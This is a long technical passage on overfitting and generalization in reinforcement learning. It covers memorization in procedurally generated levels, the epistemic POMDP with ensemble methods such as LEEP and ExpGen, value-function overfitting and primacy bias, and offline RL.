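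Results outside generated levels are similar. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that simulated robots trained in a few environments with standard methods still did much worse when the physics changed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. People have no trouble with these changes, but the agents' scores dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs. Blüml and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents rely on shortcuts. Simplified games are a useful test because greater difficulty can't explain a lower score.

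### Is memorization one thing?

The Brute's stored moves, the random rewards in the mazes and Sonic's timer are all examples of memorization, because in each case the behaviour is tied to particular training instances. But a test for one kind of memorization can fail to detect another. The maze agents passed the sticky-action test, which the Brute fails, even though they had memorized their mazes.

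The causes differ too. A stored sequence works only if the same moves keep having the same effects, so randomness during the episode is enough to break it. An agent can memorize arbitrary rewards only if there are a limited number of levels and it can tell them apart. Adding levels makes this harder, but sticky actions don't, because the levels stay just as recognizable. An agent uses the timer because the time shown correlates with progress in the training levels. More levels may weaken that correlation, but hiding the timer stops the agent from using it and shows how much of the agent's score depended on it.

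Tests with random rewards measure how much an agent can memorize when there is nothing better to learn. In the maze experiments, the larger convolutional network memorized the most noise but still generalized well with normal rewards, so memorizing noise well does not mean an agent will generalize poorly. Finding out whether an agent has memorized its actual training levels requires testing it on new ones.

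Testing an agent on new levels can reveal all three kinds of memorization, but a low score does not show which kind is responsible, or whether the agent simply learned too little. To find out, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for example by hiding the scoreboard while keeping the level the same. The levels also have to be new, which is hard to guarantee for a language model that may have read the test questions before reinforcement learning began. Nor can the test detect a bad habit that works in every level the generator produces. CoinRun agents that run to the end of the level and ignore the coin do well on new levels as long as the coin is always at the end. This is not memorization, because the agents have learned a pattern that all the levels share, but the habit fails when the coin is elsewhere.

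## Why the best policy for the training environments can be the wrong one

In reinforcement learning, the policy with the highest training return can be the wrong one to aim for, even if the training and test environments come from the same distribution. This can happen because the environments differ in a way the agent can't see, or because the agent can see everything it needs but has trained in too few environments to learn how to interpret it. Adding levels and improving the network both help training performance carry over to new environments, but they don't address this problem when the agent is still trained to maximize training return.

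### One policy for every environment

Irpan and Song propose a rule for designing generalization benchmarks, which they call the principle of unchanged optimality. A single policy should be optimal in every training and test environment. If $R_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$, there has to be a policy $\pi^*$ with

$$R_\theta(\pi^*) = \max_\pi R_\theta(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

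In supervised learning, a single function can usually achieve the lowest possible loss on every training example, and therefore also on average. It can give each photograph its own label, such as "frog" for one and "truck" for another. A conflict arises only if the same photograph appears with two different labels, as can happen when labels are noisy.

Some variation in reinforcement learning is equally harmless. New background textures in CoinRun, for example, don't change the best moves. Changes in physics can cause problems when the agent can't observe them directly. In many MuJoCo tasks, the agent sees only the position and velocity of each joint of a simulated robot. If gravity varies between environments, the agent can't infer it from a single observation, because gravity affects how velocities change over time. Two environments can therefore look identical to the agent at a given moment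 but require different actions. Hidden differences in friction cause the same problem.

Suppose a robot arm has to push with a force of 4 under weak gravity and 6 under strong gravity, and its loss is the square of its error. If both kinds of gravity are equally common, the best policy that reacts only to the current observation always pushes with a force of 5. Its loss is 1 in each environment, although a loss of 0 is possible in both. If the training set contains three environments with weak gravity and one with strong gravity, the best force for that set is 4.5, which gives an average loss of 1.25 in new environments. Only 0.25 of that comes from the unrepresentative sample. The remaining 1 would persist with any number of training environments.

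*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (2022) proves that such a shortfall can be unavoidable. Ye, Chen and colleagues construct families of environments with conflicting best actions, where any policy that cannot learn during the test falls short of the best policy for each environment by at least a fixed amount on average. In the hardest cases, that amount is at least half of the highest possible return. They point out that supervised learning never uses such a demanding standard, because it compares a classifier with the one that is best on average.

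The remedy is to give the policy the information it needs to choose the best action. A designer can add the strength of gravity to the observation, or let the policy use the history of its observations and actions. Irpan and Song cite work in which researchers trained a network with memory under randomly varied physics and found that its internal state encoded the hidden parameters. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) likewise treats gravity and friction as unobserved contexts and uses a policy that depends on history. Kirk and colleagues note that if the goal varies between environments, the agent often needs some indication of the goal.

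Access to history doesn't fully restore unchanged optimality, though. The agent has no history on its first move, so if the best first push depends on gravity, it still has to compromise between different gravity values.

### When the agent can see everything

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that a similar problem arises even when the observation contains all the necessary information. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find and feed the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can either peek through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly and succeed 100% of the time, so training favours the map.

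Suppose that the robot reads 80% of new maps correctly. It has clearly learned something about maps in general, yet it would do better by peeking. Map reading has a generalization gap of 20 percentage points and peeking has none, so selecting the strategy with the higher training score selects the worse one. A researcher could discover this by testing the robot on zoos held back from training, but not from the training return alone.

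Ghosh and colleagues describe the robot's situation with Bayesian probability. Many different MDPs are consistent with $\mathcal{D}$, everything the agent experienced in training. A prior $P(M)$ gives the probability of each MDP $M$ before training, and the posterior $P(M\mid\mathcal{D})$ gives its probability afterwards. Each $M$ describes the whole family of environments, not just one level. For the zookeeper, one $M$ could specify what every possible map means.

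From this they construct what they call the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. It has the following parts:

- A state is a pair $(M, s)$, where $M$ is the real MDP and $s$ is the current state within it.
- The agent observes $s$ but not $M$.
- Each episode starts with a draw of $M$ from $P(M\mid\mathcal{D})$ and a draw of $s_0$ from the starting states of $M$.
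- $M$ stays fixed for the whole episode, and action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $T_M(s'\mid s,a)$.
- The reward is $r_M(s,a)$.

Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in $M$. Ghosh and colleagues' central proposition is that the return of $\pi$ in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected test return given the training data:

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M)}\big[J_M(\pi)\mid\mathcal{D}\big].$$

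This holds only if the real MDP is drawn from the prior. The proof is short, since both sides are the average of $J_M(\pi)$ over the posterior. The result implies that an agent can face a partially observed problem at test time even if every environment is fully observed.

The best policy for a POMDP generally needs memory, because events early in an episode are evidence about which $M$ the agent is in, and a policy that depends only on the current state can't use that evidence. The best memoryless policy may have to choose some actions at random. An ordinary MDP requires neither memory nor randomness, because it always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state.

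### Guessing until the answer is right

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on a task that is as close as possible to supervised learning. The task uses FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its label until it is right or has made 20 guesses, losing 1 point for each wrong guess.

A smaller version with three labels can be worked out by hand. Suppose that, for a new picture, the agent's training leaves it with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the labels "coat", "dress" and "shirt". The best policy works by elimination. It guesses "coat" first, then "dress", then "shirt", and loses on average

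$$0.6\cdot 0 + 0.3\cdot 1 + 0.1\cdot 2 = 0.5.$$

A policy without memory can't eliminate anything, because the picture looks the same after a wrong guess. It can only choose each label $y$ with some fixed probability $q_y$. If $y$ is correct, the average number of wrong guesses before the first right one is $1/q_y - 1$. With $p_y$ for the probability that $y$ is correct, and no limit on the number of guesses, the expected loss is

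$$\sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{q_y}-1\right) = \sum_y \frac{p_y}{q_y} - 1.$$

This is smallest when each $q_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$, which here means guessing "coat" 47% of the time, "dress" 33% and "shirt" 19%. The loss is then

$$\Big(\sum_y\sqrt{p_y}\Big)^2 - 1 = (0.7746+0.5477+0.3162)^2 - 1 \approx 1.68.$$

Guessing each label as often as it is correct, so that $q_y = p_y$, gives a loss of $3 - 1 = 2$, the same as guessing uniformly at random. The square root shifts some probability towards the unlikely labels, which would otherwise take very long to come up.

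A policy that always repeats its top guess is right 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, it loses a point at every step until the episode ends. Across all cases, it loses an average of 0.4 points per step.

| Policy | Average loss with one guess | Average loss with up to 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Random, square-root probabilities | 0.60 | 1.68 |
| Random, equal probabilities | 0.67 | 2.00 |
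| Repeating the top guess | 0.40 | 8.00 |

If the agent gets only one guess, the task is ordinary classification, and the best policy is to choose the most probable label. The agent is just as uncertain as when it can guess repeatedly, but uncertainty requires a different kind of policy only when the agent can act again after seeing a result.

The problem doesn't show up in training. The agent learns the labels of its training pictures, so its first guess there is always right, and neither elimination nor repetition loses anything. In the zoo, the worse strategy earns a higher training return, whereas here a good policy and a terrible one can earn the same.

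Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, the value-learning network from the Atari experiments, on 10,000 pictures. To rule out poor exploration, they gave it the outcome of every guess for every picture in advance. On test pictures, it kept repeating its wrong guesses. They compared it with a variant that guessed at random after a wrong first guess and with an agent that eliminated guesses that had failed. All three performed equally well in training, but DQN did worst on new pictures. For example, if an agent's first guess is right for 85% of new pictures, repeating wrong guesses loses an average of 3 points per picture, while guessing at random after the first mistake loses about 1.3.

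The task satisfies unchanged optimality, since one policy, giving every picture its correct label, is optimal for all training and test pictures. But the principle ensures only that such a policy exists. An agent with limited training data may be unable to find it, and the best policy given what the agent knows can be quite different.

### Why agreement and added noise are not enough

Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy can be optimal in nearly all of the possible MDPs without being a safe choice. Suppose that an action called "switch" earns 1 point per step in 99% of the possible MDPs and loses 199 points per step in the other 1%, while "stay" always earns 0. Always switching is optimal with 99% probability, but its expected reward is $0.99 - 1.99 = -1$ per step. An agent that picks between the two actions at random loses only half as much on average.

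The best action may not even be optimal in any of the possible MDPs. In a second example, one switch earns 1 point and another loses 2, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Either switch has an expected reward of −0.5, so the best policy without memory always stays. Staying is never the best action in either MDP, so a method that only chooses between the optimal policies for the two MDPs would never stay. An agent that remembers its rewards can do better in a long episode by trying one switch, which loses 0.5 points on average, and then using the one that earns 1 point for the rest of the episode.

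Adding randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem either. In a task with ten successive choices between left and right, suppose the goal is equally likely to be at the end of ten lefts or ten rights, and the agent returns to the start if it misses. The best policy without memory picks its first direction at random and keeps going that way, so it succeeds in half of its attempts. If it also has a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each of the nine later choices, it succeeds in only 19% of them. Completely random play succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Randomness helps only where the agent is uncertain, which may partly explain why adding it everywhere gave such different results in CoinRun and in the mazes.

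### An ensemble that disagrees

Nobody can compute the posterior over MDPs for a game played from images. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with several policies that have seen different training levels. Their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), works as follows:

1. Draw several overlapping sets of levels at random from the training levels. Each set stands for one possible version of the game.
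2. Train one policy on each set, with a penalty for disagreeing with the combined policy.
3. To combine the policies, give each action the highest probability that any of them assigns to it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

For policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, the combined policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}.$$

If all the policies choose the same action, the agent takes it. If three out of four policies give left a probability of 100% and the fourth gives right 100%, the agent goes each way half the time. An average would give 75% and 25%, and the square-root rule from the guessing game would give 63% and 37%, so the maximum gives the minority action more probability than either. This has an effect only if the evaluator lets the agent draw its actions at random.

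Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels for each game. They chose games in which earlier work had found a large generalization gap. They compared LEEP with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, plus a bonus for unpredictable actions. LEEP scored higher on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. The four policies together played no more than the single PPO agent.

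With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the disagreement penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and averaging the policies also scored lower than taking the maximum.

Later results on the full benchmark were much less favourable to LEEP. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, ran it on all 16 Procgen games for 25 million steps. Its average score on new levels was higher than PPO's in Maze, Heist and BigFish but lower in the other 13 games, though several of those differences were small. In Miner, LEEP scored 1.1 and PPO 7.8, but LEEP's training score was only 1.9, so it had not learned to play even the training levels well. LEEP is therefore not a general solution, although partial observability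 may explain why agents fail in mazes.

### Exploring at test time

When the ensemble disagrees, LEEP in effect acts at random. This is a slow way to explore a maze because the agent keeps undoing its own moves. Zisselman and colleagues instead trained a separate policy to explore, rewarding it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen in the episode. After training on 200 mazes, its exploration score was only 1.7% lower in new mazes than in the training mazes, compared with a drop of 38.8% for agents trained to reach the goal.

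A plausible reason is that a route to the exit is specific to one maze, while a good way of exploring works in many. For example, a person can explore a maze without knowing its layout by keeping one hand on the wall. The exploration policy reached over 90% of the score of a program that follows this rule.

The full method, ExpGen, combines the explorer with ten policies trained to maximize the game's reward. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, after which the ten may agree again. The table shows average scores after training on 200 levels. The maximum is 10 in both games, and the benchmark's reference scores for trivial play are 5 in Maze and 3.5 in Heist.

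| Method | Maze: training | Maze: new levels | Heist: training | Heist: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 7.4 |

In Maze, the training scores are within half a point of each other, so most of the difference on new levels comes from what the agents do when they are unsure. The explorer is essential, since replacing it with random actions lowered the score on new mazes to 6.2. ExpGen needs much more training than one PPO agent, but doubling PPO's training to 50 million steps raised its score on new mazes only to 5.8.

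Exploration made much less difference in most other games. In BigFish and Plunder, ExpGen scored far below IDAAC, a method that trains the network to ignore irrelevant features of the screen. The main difficulty in those games is probably recognizing which features matter, and exploration doesn't help with that.

### Memory alone does not help

The best test policy generally needs memory, but adding memory to the network isn't always enough. When Zisselman and colleagues did this with PPO, the training score in Maze rose from 9.1 to 9.5, but the score on new mazes was 5.4, slightly lower than without memory.

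An experiment with invisible mazes shows why the best policy for the training environments can fail in new ones. The agent sees only its own position, not the walls or the goal, but it has memory and can find the walls by bumping into them. After training on 128 such mazes, it solved 85% of them but did no better than a random policy in new ones. It apparently used its memory to work out which training maze it was in, then followed the stored route. The agent had no visual details to overfit to, so making observations less specific doesn't prevent this kind of memorization. It needs training that rewards exploring unfamiliar surroundings, but a fixed set of environments becomes familiar once the agent has trained in them often enough.

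Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, get around this by changing whom the agent imitates. They asked people to play Maze and Heist while seeing either the whole level or only the area around the character. Players with the restricted view had to explore and took about 52 steps per maze instead of 29. The researchers then trained networks with memory to copy each group, and gave both networks the full view. The two networks did about equally well on the 200 training levels. On new levels, the network that copied the restricted-view players kept improving during training, while the other got slightly worse. In a separate test with 100 training levels, the network that copied the full-view players still overfitted, even though it was given more than twice as many games so that both groups contributed the same number of steps.

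The same idea worked on a real robot arm that had to insert pegs into matching holes. Operators demonstrated the task with a square and a star. When they could see the hole, the trained robot succeeded in 20% of its attempts with a plus-shaped peg and 17% with an ellipse. When the researchers masked the hole on the operators' screen, those rates rose to 100% and 96%. But obscuring too much did harm. With heavy random noise on the image, the operators succeeded in only 58% of their attempts, and the robot did badly even with the shapes it had trained on. These agents learned by imitation and not from rewards, but the results also support the conclusion that an efficient solution to a known task can generalize poorly to an unknown one.

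*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bayesian argument to language models. In its simplest experiment, a small network sees one of three symbols and has to produce it three times in a row. It trains on two of the symbols and is tested on the third. Ordinary reinforcement learning memorized the two training answers and failed on the new symbol. A network trained to abandon sequences that had earned no reward and try others solved both the training and test tasks. On mathematics problems, the corresponding method for language models beat GRPO, a standard training algorithm, by only 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points on average.

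The difference in feedback may explain why the gain was so much smaller. In the symbol task, the episode continues until the answer is right, so the network gets a signal that its earlier attempts were wrong. A language model normally receives no reward while solving a test problem, so it has to determine on its own whether an approach has failed. In the guessing game, too, the agent would benefit much less from guessing again if nobody told it that its guess was wrong.

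### What the argument depends on

The equation for the expected test return holds only if the real environment is a plausible draw from the epistemic POMDP's prior. How much a bad prior matters depends on how many points a mistake loses. Suppose the agent in the guessing game has its probabilities backwards, so that "coat" is right 10% of the time and "shirt" 60%. Elimination then loses 1.5 points on average and never more than 2. The random policy with square-root probabilities loses about 3.2 on average without a limit on guesses, and repetition loses 18 over 20 guesses. An agent that loses little while correcting itself doesn't need an accurate prior. But if trying an action once can lose 199 points, whether to try it depends almost entirely on the prior. Zisselman and colleagues warn against exploring at test time where a wrong action could lead to disaster.

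Another weakness of ensembles is that their members can share the same mistake. If all the policies have learned to run to the end of a CoinRun level and ignore the coin, they will agree wherever the coin is, and neither LEEP nor ExpGen will detect the problem. Disagreement between policies trained on different subsets of the levels reveals only the uncertainty caused by having too few training levels.

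The definition of zero-shot generalization that Kirk and colleagues use measures only the return, and it allows a policy to depend on the history of the episode, so an agent can adapt during a test as long as it does so within a single episode. One could object that an agent that needs several guesses is learning during the test rather than generalizing. Allowing this seems reasonable, though, since a robot that tries a second door after finding the first one locked is more useful than one that keeps pushing. But the test return then combines two abilities, knowing what to do in a new environment and recovering when that knowledge fails. In the FashionMNIST experiment, a researcher could separate them by reporting the accuracy of the first guess alongside the total loss.

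The limit of one episode also affects how much exploration is worthwhile. With a single episode, every exploratory step lowers the return unless what the agent learns from it makes up the loss before the episode ends. With many episodes in the same environment, an agent can use the first few to explore, and what it learned in training matters less as the number of episodes grows. Ye and colleagues prove that, for some families of environments, knowing the exact distribution of environments in advance can eventually reduce an agent's total regret by at most a factor of 16, compared with an algorithm that knows nothing about the distribution.

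Whether adding training environments reduces the problem depends on its cause. A zookeeper that has seen enough maps will read more than 95% of new ones correctly, and following the map is then the better strategy. Ye and colleagues show that the number of training environments needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best average return grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, as in supervised learning. Zisselman and colleagues derive a bound for imitation in which the error from unfamiliar tasks scales with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training tasks and $I$ measures how much the demonstrator knows about each one. Their robot results fit this, since restricting the operators' view helped more with two training shapes than with five. Adaptive behaviour is therefore most valuable when training environments are few relative to their variety, as in Maze with 50 or 200 levels. Hidden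 gravity is different because the observation doesn't include it. A policy that receives only the current positions and velocities has to compromise however many environments it trains in, while one with memory can start to infer the gravity after its first few moves.

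## Overfitting of value functions and of policies learned from fixed data

Most evidence of overfitting in reinforcement learning comes from comparing returns in training levels with returns in new ones. But many algorithms also train a network to predict a target value for each stored example. Researchers can test for overfitting there as they would in supervised learning, by holding out some examples. The test is more complicated than in supervised learning because most of each target value comes from the network's own predictions.

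### One update, step by step

DQN, the value-learning network from the Atari experiments, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return an agent will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent stores each transition, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, in a memory called the replay buffer. One temporal-difference (TD) update has four steps:

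1. Draw a transition $(s,a,r,s')$ from the buffer.
2. Compute the estimated value of every action in the next state $s'$ and take the largest.
3. Calculate the target $y = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\bar{Q}(s',a')$.
4. Change the network slightly to reduce the squared difference $(y - Q(s,a))^2$.

Here $\bar{Q}$ is an older copy of the network that the algorithm updates periodically. The difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$ is the TD error. Its average over everything random in the next step is the Bellman error. Step 4 is supervised learning with $y$ as the label.

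Suppose the agent in the five-by-five maze moves from a cell two steps from the exit to the cell just left of the exit. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no slips, the correct values in the new cell are 1 for moving right, 0.9 for bumping into the wall above, and 0.81 for each of the other two moves. The network estimates these values as 0.95, 1.02, 0.78 and 0.77. The errors average zero, but the target uses the largest estimate, 1.02, so it is 0.918 instead of 0.9. Choosing the largest of several noisy estimates favors those that are too high, and the same selection effect inflates training scores. The overestimate spreads because it enters the targets for cells further back. *On the Reduction of Variance and Overestimation of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) credits Thrun and Schwartz with the first study of this overestimation, in 1993.

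Finite data cause a different error. If the floor is slippery and the only recorded attempt at this move failed, the recorded next state is the cell where the agent started, and the target is about 0.81. A network that fits this target exactly has fitted a chance outcome, much like a classifier that fits a mislabeled photograph. Finally, the targets, which serve as labels, change for every transition in the buffer each time the algorithm updates $\bar{Q}$, including transitions that the network had already fitted well.

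### Too many updates on too little data

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, separated these sources of error in eight problems small enough to compute the true values, such as grid worlds and a simplified Mountain Car. They recorded the sequence of value functions from one normal training run, then repeated each fitting step with different amounts of data. Since the targets were the same every time, any difference came from the data. The exact Bellman error on the current policy's states was higher with fewer samples. In separate training runs, fewer samples also led to lower returns.

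With too few updates per sample, the agent learned slowly, and with too many, it could learn quickly at first but then overfit. Stopping each fitting step at the best moment improved returns modestly, but Fu and colleagues could identify that moment only because they knew the true Bellman errors and returns. Limiting the network's capacity, the classical remedy for overfitting, did more harm than good. Large networks overfitted but still performed best, probably because a network has to represent every value function along the way to the solution, and small ones couldn't.

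Moving targets did little harm on their own. When Fu and colleagues removed sampling error, updating the targets immediately usually gave the fastest learning and the best final result. Only the smallest networks did slightly better with slower updates.

Early overfitting can have lasting effects on an agent that collects its own data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues used SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one condition, they paused after the first 100 transitions and updated the networks 100,000 times on only those transitions, then resumed normal training with one update per step. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

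Nikishin and colleagues tested whether bad data could explain this, since an agent that moves badly collects poor experience. They took an agent that had failed because it made nine updates per step, and gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized copy. The copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from them.

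Their remedy is to reinitialize some or all of the network's layers periodically while keeping the buffer. In 26 Atari games, resets raised the average score of an algorithm called SPR from 0.380 to 0.478. The averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. On simulated control tasks, SAC's score rose from 501 to 656, and the score of DrQ, which learns from images, rose from 569 to 762. The confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for SPR or DrQ. Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step, and with 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's performance.

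Nikishin and colleagues call the primacy bias a form of overfitting, which describes how the damage starts but not why it lasts. In supervised learning, more data normally reduce overfitting. Here the agent received thousands of times more data and failed to fit them, which is closer to underfitting. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes a "capacity loss" in which networks gradually become less able to fit new targets during reinforcement learning. It also attributes some memorization to the unstructured targets early in training, and proposes distillation, training a new network to copy the finished one.

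### Holding back transitions

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, investigated why SAC gets worse when it makes more updates per step. They applied the standard supervised test, measuring TD error on transitions the agent had not trained on. They also ruled out other explanations one at a time, mainly on a task with a simulated swimming fish.

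In one study, agents were first trained on recordings from a successful agent, to rule out poor exploration as the cause of failure. Performance still fell as the number of updates rose. It also fell when the recordings were shuffled so that the kind of data no longer changed during training. Overestimated values for unrecorded actions explained some failures on other tasks, but not the failure on the fish task. TD error on held-out data did rise with the number of updates.

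Li and colleagues then used several measures to choose between 1, 3, 9 and 20 updates per step. For each measure, the table shows the chosen setting's average rank by return, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Choosing at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

| Measure used for the choice | Fish task | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD error on held-out transitions | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| TD error on training transitions | 2.44 | 1.70 |
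| Bias of the value estimates | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Overestimation of the policy's actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Held-out error was a good guide on the fish task, where training error was almost useless, but its advantage across all seven tasks was small. Li and colleagues say that held-out error indicates when many updates will fail but doesn't prove that overfitting is the reason.

Held-out TD errors also aren't comparable between agents that have collected different data. An agent that never finds a maze's exit can predict a value of 0 everywhere and have zero TD error on both training and held-out transitions. Li and colleagues therefore trained five agents with different kinds of regularization on one shared buffer, and favoured the agent with the lowest held-out error when choosing which should act. Over 13 tasks, this approach had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, while the best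 single regularizer had 3.60. In one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, it settled on the wrong regularizer.

### Small errors and wrong values

A low Bellman error on held-out data can go with badly wrong values, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the value error, the estimated value minus the true value under a given policy. The Bellman error is then

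$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

Value errors in the same direction largely cancel in the Bellman error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if every estimate is too high by 1, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each estimate is too high or too low by 1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1, although the values are equally inaccurate. In this case, the Bellman error is a better guide to choosing actions than the size of the value errors, because adding 1 to every value doesn't change which action looks best, while random errors might.

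Missing data are more dangerous. Suppose an agent at a fork can go right, which earns 10 points and ends the episode, or left into a corridor, where there is nothing to earn. The data contain both first moves but nothing that happens inside the corridor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a network could have these estimates:

| | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Going right at the fork | 10 | 10 |
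| Going left at the fork | 90 | 0 |
| Walking on in the corridor | 100 | 0 |

The equation for going left is $90 = 0 + 0.9\cdot 100$, so the Bellman error is zero on every recorded transition, but the agent will go left and earn nothing. Holding out some of the data doesn't reveal the problem, because the held-out transitions are examples of the same two moves and also have zero error. Held-out data can reveal that a network has fitted chance patterns in its training sample, but not that something is missing from the whole dataset.

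Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robots. They estimated the values of an expert policy from data collected by a noisy version of that policy, and measured the Bellman error and the value error on a separate test dataset. Bellman residual minimization reduces the Bellman error directly by adjusting the estimates for both the current state and the next one, while fitted Q-evaluation treats the next state's estimate as fixed, as DQN does. The table gives the results for a simulated humanoid, with value errors as fractions of the average true value.

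| Noise in the data | Residual minimization: Bellman error | Residual minimization: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, fitted Q-evaluation had almost 7,000 times the Bellman error of the other method but a sixth of its value error. Its value error was lower because it computes its training targets using estimates for actions missing from the data, and those estimates were roughly right. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that TD learning therefore needs a network that generalizes during training, whereas supervised learning needs one that generalizes afterwards.

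This result does not necessarily contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the comparisons differ. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that the two errors are strongly correlated for a single algorithm tested on data from the policy it evaluates. Li and colleagues compared versions of one algorithm that learned from the same data, which is probably why their measure was useful. Held-out TD error can help to tune an algorithm, but it is not a general measure of how good a policy is.

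### Values that identify the level

Even accurate value estimates can harm a policy's generalization if the policy and value function share a network. PPO and similar algorithms train a policy alongside a value function, which they use to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. When agents learn from images, the policy and value function usually share most of their layers. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training the value function then causes those layers to encode information about individual levels.

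Their example is two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. Both start with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and in both the agent should move right. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the opening positions have values of about 7.9 and 6.1. The rest of each level is off the screen, and the only visible differences are decorative, such as the background colour. To predict both values, the network has to use these differences to tell the levels apart. A policy that relies on the same features may then react to a background colour that is irrelevant in a new level.

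Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but scored higher on new levels. This fits their argument but is weak evidence for it, since adding levels makes level lengths harder to memorize and would improve the policy anyway.

They test the argument more directly by changing the algorithm. Using two separate networks alone doesn't work, because the policy's own training signal is too noisy for it to learn useful visual features. Their method, DAAC, therefore also trains the policy network to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the policy would normally do. The advantage of moving right at the start, for example, is similar in short and long levels. Another version, IDAAC, adds a penalty for features that reveal which of two screens came first in an episode.

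On a scale where PPO scores 100, DAAC scored 131 on the training levels of the 16 Procgen games and 162 on new ones. Its strongest competitor, PPG, scored higher in training, with 145, but lower on new levels, with 152. IDAAC scored only about one point higher than DAAC on both sets of levels. Raileanu and Fergus also tested two variants in four games. One kept a shared network but added the advantage task, and the other kept separate networks but had the policy's network predict values. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels, so the gain depends on keeping value prediction out of the policy's network. They say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

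DAAC's separate value network still appears to memorize how long the levels are. This does little harm, because the agent needs that network only during training, on levels it has already seen. The argument also depends on part of the level being hidden, because an agent that sees the whole maze can in principle compute the distance to the exit without recognizing the maze.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

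In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded data and can't collect more. This is useful where trying things out is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine. The recorded data is a literal training set, which stays the same whatever the policy does. But the learned policy still determines which states the agent will visit later, and these may not be in the data.

The fork shows why this is harder than learning online. An agent that can act would walk into the corridor, find nothing, store that experience and correct its estimate. An offline agent keeps the estimate of 100, and taking the maximum over actions makes it favour such errors. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this over-generalization. Updates use only recorded state-action pairs, so every other value depends entirely on how the network generalizes. Some methods avoid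 the problem by never using the values of unrecorded actions, but according to the paper this is too conservative when the best actions are missing from the data. Other methods, called pessimistic, deliberately underestimate the values of actions that the data don't cover.

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) reports that offline agents often do badly not only because of value errors but also because the policy fails in states the data don't cover, even if it is accurate in states they do. It also found that data from a worse policy can help if they cover more states.

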